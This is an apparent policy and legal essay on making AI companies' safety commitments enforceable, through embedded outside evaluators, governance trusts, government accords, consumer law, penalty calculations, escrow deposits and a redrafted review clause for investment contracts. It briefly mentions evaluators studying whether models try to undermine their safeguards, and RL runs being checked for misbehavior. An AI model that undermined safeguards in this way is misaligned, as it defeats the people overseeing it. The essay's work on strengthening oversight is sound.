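### Evaluators who work inside the company

A right to inspect records, like the one CFIUS negotiates, lets an outsider check on a company from time to time, while a resident evaluator works inside the company. Anthropic compares this to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026; roughly, "Anthropic grants an NGO employee access"). In September 2026 Amodei pledged to admit such evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

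Anthropic has gone further. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, but METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Previously, METR had to work mostly from documents. For example, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report and on answers to more than two dozen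 questions.

OpenAI named four outside assessors on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms vary a good deal, as do those of Anthropic's evaluators:

| Evaluator | Company | Work | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assesses risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
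| SecureBio | Anthropic | Reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people study for four months whether models try to undermine their safeguards | May speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved |
| METR | OpenAI | Looks for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward | Narrower than the survey METR proposed |
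| Transluce | OpenAI | Examines for six weeks how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analyzes the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the program but thinks it falls well short of Altman's pledge. He notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That check is the most important one for a safety condition, because a team that studies one training run would not notice a company quietly testing an unreviewed model on the public, as Microsoft did in India.

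Access to staff is also limited. Assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report that.

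Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders on safety. All three had worked closely with METR on its report about the Hugging Face attack, and they argue that the new rules make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, a contract that relies on evaluators should give them the right to interview any employee privately and protect employees who speak to them.

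Companies sometimes object that outsiders know too little to judge their models. This was a serious problem for DeepMind's board in 2015, but METR and Apollo now employ people who evaluate models full time. Independent evaluators may be harder to find than knowledgeable ones. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, calls for evaluators that no AI company owns or governs, that do no other significant business with one, and whose pay does not depend on their findings. A contract could also prevent either party from choosing or dismissing the evaluator alone.

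Companies can easily withdraw access they gave voluntarily. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the British government's AI testing institute before release, the first time this had happened with a major model. Public investigators with legal powers can also struggle to get information. California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*). No court has tested this claim, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. An evaluator who already has access to the records would avoid a dispute over subpoenas.

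### Giving someone outside the deal the power to act

The simplest way to give an outsider standing to sue is to name one in the contract as a third-party beneficiary. For example, an investor and a laboratory could agree that a university institute may enforce their review clause. Unlike Ben & Jerry's directors, the institute could then sue without asking either company. But it would have no payment at stake and probably little money for lawyers, so the parties should set up a legal fund at closing. Even then, the institute might hesitate to sue companies whose models its researchers want to study.

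A guardian can also have power over the company itself. The most prominent example in AI is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a single special share that lets it elect four of Anthropic's seven directors (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). The share gives the trustees no claim on Anthropic's profits. The trust is intended to have five independent trustees (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). In January 2026 it appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice (Anthropic, 2026).

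If Anthropic's chief executive insisted on releasing a model that the trustees considered reckless, they could not stop the release or fire him themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They could replace their four directors with people who would do so, since four votes are a majority of the board, but the model might be out before the new directors met. The trustees might also face a revolt by staff and investors like the one that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. Their power is better suited to choosing careful directors in advance than to stopping a particular release.

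Anthropic has also limited the votes of its business partners. It created Class N shares mainly for strategic partners, which carry no general voting rights except where the law requires them. Amazon and Google each own a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offering price. A partner without a vote can't use its shares to block a merger, the way Microsoft reportedly could at OpenAI. But a partner may still have influence as a supplier, because Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

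Anthropic's seven co-founders control another special share, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most other shareholder matters, so they decide who fills the three board seats that the trust does not. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the usual requirement that only independent directors sit on the nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on that committee (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*).

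Investors will accept a strong guardian of this kind in a company they badly want to own, though founders who ask for one may be told otherwise. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's shares because it is a public benefit corporation. The prospectus also warned that the company's structure could lead to decisions that reduce the value of the stock, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Anthropic still set its share price at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and the stock gained more than 34 percent on its first day. Investors might have paid even more for a company without a trust, and a less successful laboratory would have less freedom to set terms.

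### Promises that the government may enforce

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough power, bring in outside evaluators, and have an independent board committee review reports on the controls. President Trump called the accord "morally binding," but the government announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord has had some effect, since Anthropic and OpenAI both cite it in connection with their evaluator programs, but a company that abandons it breaks no contract.

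Breaking a safety promise might also violate consumer law. The day after the signing, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) explains the legal tests for deceptive and unfair business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important, and a company needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. For example, a company that tells customers its agents run in "isolated" environments may have to show that it had good grounds for saying so. To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits.

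The investigation began in the summer, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The FTC was reportedly drafting demands for documents and testimony, but by October 7 Brinsa had seen no report that it had sent them. The FTC also plans to ask METR for information. Such requests make resident evaluators more useful to the public but may make companies more reluctant to admit them, because an evaluator's notes could become evidence.

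Consumer law has limits as a safety tool. Speculative harm does not count as an unfair injury, so the FTC could not act just because a model seems dangerous. On the day Anthropic went public, Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*), but the FTC would struggle to prove that a company had not been confident enough.

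Some states have made published safety policies legally binding. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under the California law, a company can be fined for skipping a review it promised in its framework, even if no business partner objects.

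However, the company writes the framework itself and can promise little in it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers internal models only in some cases. California may tighten its law. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a group of experts to recommend improvements within two months and to help develop a "kill switch" for rogue models.

### How large a penalty has to be

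A penalty deters a company only if breaking the promise costs more, on average, than keeping it. Suppose a laboratory would earn an extra $500 million by releasing a model before its safety review, and has a 30 percent chance of being caught. The penalty would have to exceed $500 million divided by 0.3, or about $1.67 billion, for the expected cost of the breach to outweigh the gain.

Better detection lowers that figure quickly:

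| Chance of detecting the breach | Penalty needed to remove a $500 million gain |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | More than $5 billion |
| 30 percent | More than about $1.67 billion |
| 60 percent | More than about $833 million |
| 90 percent | More than about $556 million |

An evaluator who raises the chance of detection from 30 to 60 percent therefore halves the necessary penalty. Existing fines are far below these amounts. At a 30 percent chance of detection, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would deter only a breach worth less than $300,000. Fines for several violations could add up, but the laboratory in the example would have to commit more than 1,600 violations for the total to deter it.

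Forcing a company to give up the profits from a risky practice, as California hopes to do with OpenAI, removes the incentive only if the state catches every breach. If the laboratory in the example had to hand over all $500 million whenever it was caught, it would lose $150 million on average and still come out $350 million ahead.

The $1.67 billion figure leaves out factors that make deterrence harder. A detected breach may go unpunished because the claimant settles or loses. If only half of detected breaches led to payment, the penalty would have to double to about $3.33 billion. Companies also care less about money they will pay years from now. If the laboratory discounts future costs by 10 percent a year and expects to pay after three years, that delay alone raises the required penalty from $1.67 billion to about $2.22 billion. A start-up may not have that much, and bankruptcy limits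 what it can lose. A very large penalty also gives the company more reason to hide the breach, which could lower the chance of detection.

Other omitted factors could make a laboratory more likely to keep its word. A laboratory that broke a promise might lose customers and researchers even if it paid nothing, and some executives would keep a promise without any penalty.

Most importantly, the penalty calculation leaves out harm to the public. It starts from what the company gains, so it would set the same penalty for a model that insults a few users and for one that helps someone shut down a power grid. For severe harm, the parties need a way to stop the release beforehand.

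### Court orders, deposits and licenses that end

An order for specific performance protects the public only if it comes before a model is released. The contract should therefore allow an emergency hearing and require notice, for example 30 days before anyone outside the laboratory gets a new model. A judge may still refuse to stop the release, just as one denied the emergency order that Ben & Jerry's directors sought.

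If the parties agree on damages in advance, a founder only has to prove the breach, not the size of the loss. But American courts generally refuse to enforce a sum that is out of proportion to the likely or actual loss and so works as a punishment. English courts allow more if the claimant has a legitimate interest in performance, but they too reject sums that are out of all proportion to that interest. A clause that set damages at $1.67 billion, based on the calculation above, might therefore be void. Lawyers can reduce this risk by writing the payment as the price of an option, such as a fee for releasing early, but the contract then permits the early release it was supposed to prevent.

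Putting the money in escrow means the claimant does not have to collect it from an unwilling company. A neutral bank holds the deposit and releases it when an arbitrator finds a breach. The parties still have to decide who receives it. Founders who would receive the money themselves have a reason to allege breaches that didn't happen, but they have less reason to pursue real ones if it all goes to a charity. A sensible compromise would pay the claimant's costs and give the rest to a charity that neither side controls. The rule against penalties still applies to money in escrow, so the sum must be defensible.

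The threat of losing a license may deter an investor more than a financial penalty would. An investor might lose its right to sell the laboratory's next model if it skips a review of the current one. The laboratory can enforce this by withholding the new model, much as Anthropic could have declined to supply the Department of Defense with updates. The main weakness is that this remedy works only while the laboratory owns the technology. A buyer that acquires the whole company needs no license, unless the founders first place the key patents and model weights in a separate trust. Losing the license could also hurt customers who depend on the investor's products, so the parties might agree to suspend only new models and leave existing ones in service.

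### Amending a condition with an outsider's consent

The parties can agree that no waiver or amendment takes effect until an outsider consents. California's attorney general has this role in the memorandum with OpenAI, and a private deal could give it to an institute or a retired judge. The contract should state that the outsider's rights are permanent, because under American and English law the original parties can generally remove a beneficiary's rights until the beneficiary has accepted or relied on them.

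Public notice is a less demanding check. California requires a developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A contract can go further and require publication before the change takes effect, so that employees, customers and officials have time to object. But notice alone can't stop the change, and companies may resist publishing terms that reveal their plans to competitors.

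A guardian also needs protection from amendments to its own powers. Willison (2026) found in documents filed in Delaware that Anthropic's 2021 articles committed it to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later versions refer to humanity's "long term benefit". The new wording may well be better, but the change shows that a company can rewrite even its statement of purpose. The shareholders' power to remove Anthropic's guardians, which Fried and Reiter described, may have survived the listing. If it did, and the founders' special share counts toward the vote, investors could use that power only together with the founders.

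Requiring an outsider's consent to changes makes a condition harder to change even when it should be changed. An institute with that power might insist on a test that no longer measures anything useful. The parties can limit this risk by requiring no consent for changes that make the condition stricter, and by letting an arbitrator approve a replacement that protects the public at least as well. They should also name a successor in case the institute closes.

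### Redrafting "no release before a joint safety review"

Suppose a technology company invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory and receives a license to sell its models. The draft contract's only safety condition is "no release before a joint safety review." Microsoft and OpenAI's joint board had a similar task. The terms below are invented, and each adds one mechanism to strengthen the clause. In them, the Reviewer is an outside institute that both parties choose before closing.

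| Device | New wording | What it costs the parties |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Neither party may use a new model outside the team that trained it until the Reviewer has tested it for 30 days and confirmed that it meets the agreed standard." | Up to a month per model, and the final decision on timing |
| Checking | "The Reviewer may keep staff at both companies, read deployment records and interview any employee in private." | Salaries and security checks, and a greater risk of leaks |
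| Enforcement | "The Reviewer may enforce this clause in its own name, using a legal fund of $20 million that the parties provide at closing." | $20 million, and the chance to settle a breach quietly |
| Remedy | "A court may order a party to withdraw an unreviewed model. That party also loses its $1 billion deposit." | The use of $1 billion each for as long as the clause lasts |
| Amendment | "No waiver or amendment takes effect until the Reviewer has consented and the parties have published it for 60 days." | Flexibility and some commercial secrecy |

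The trigger is probably the most expensive change. If early release is worth $500 million, as in the earlier example, even one month's delay could cost more than everything else in the table. The laboratory can reduce the cost by letting the Reviewer test unfinished versions during training, so that much of the review is done by the time the model is finished. The word "confirmed" also means that the laboratory must obtain approval rather than just hold a review. An investor that refuses to give an outsider the final decision might accept a 90-day limit, after which the laboratory's board could release the model if it published its reasons.

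A $1 billion deposit would cost each party $50 million a year if it could otherwise earn five percentage points more on that money. Resident staff would cost much less, at $3 million a year for six people paid an assumed $500,000 each. They would also make the deposit more effective by helping the Reviewer detect more breaches. The deposit is too small to deter a breach that gains a party $500 million if the Reviewer detects 30 percent of breaches, but large enough if it detects 60 percent. The parties would also have to justify the size of the deposit to a court, perhaps by pointing to the cost of withdrawing a model and notifying everyone who used it.

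Replacing the joint board with a Reviewer also reduces a problem with competition law. An investor that builds its own models, as Microsoft does, could use a joint board to delay a competitor's product. The problem is greater when rival laboratories agree on a common condition. If they all promised not to release a model until the others were ready, a regulator might see that as restricting supply. Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust exemption so that laboratories can coordinate on safety. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests and warned that they could look like "moat digging", an attempt by the leading companies to protect their position.

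OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a more limited arrangement, a binding agreement to test each other's commercially available models, according to Fladgate. Each would get ordinary customer access and promise not to keep the other's data. Neither would decide when the other may release a model, which should make the agreement easier to defend. The agreement would also do less for safety, because the tests would cover only models already on sale. An independent Reviewer could examine unreleased models from several laboratories without telling any of them about the others' plans.

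Founders who cannot get all five changes should press hardest for the Reviewer's right to sue and its right to refuse amendments, because the investor will have little reason to grant either after closing. The parties can improve the tests and adjust the number of resident staff later, and the investor may want better tests for its own protection.
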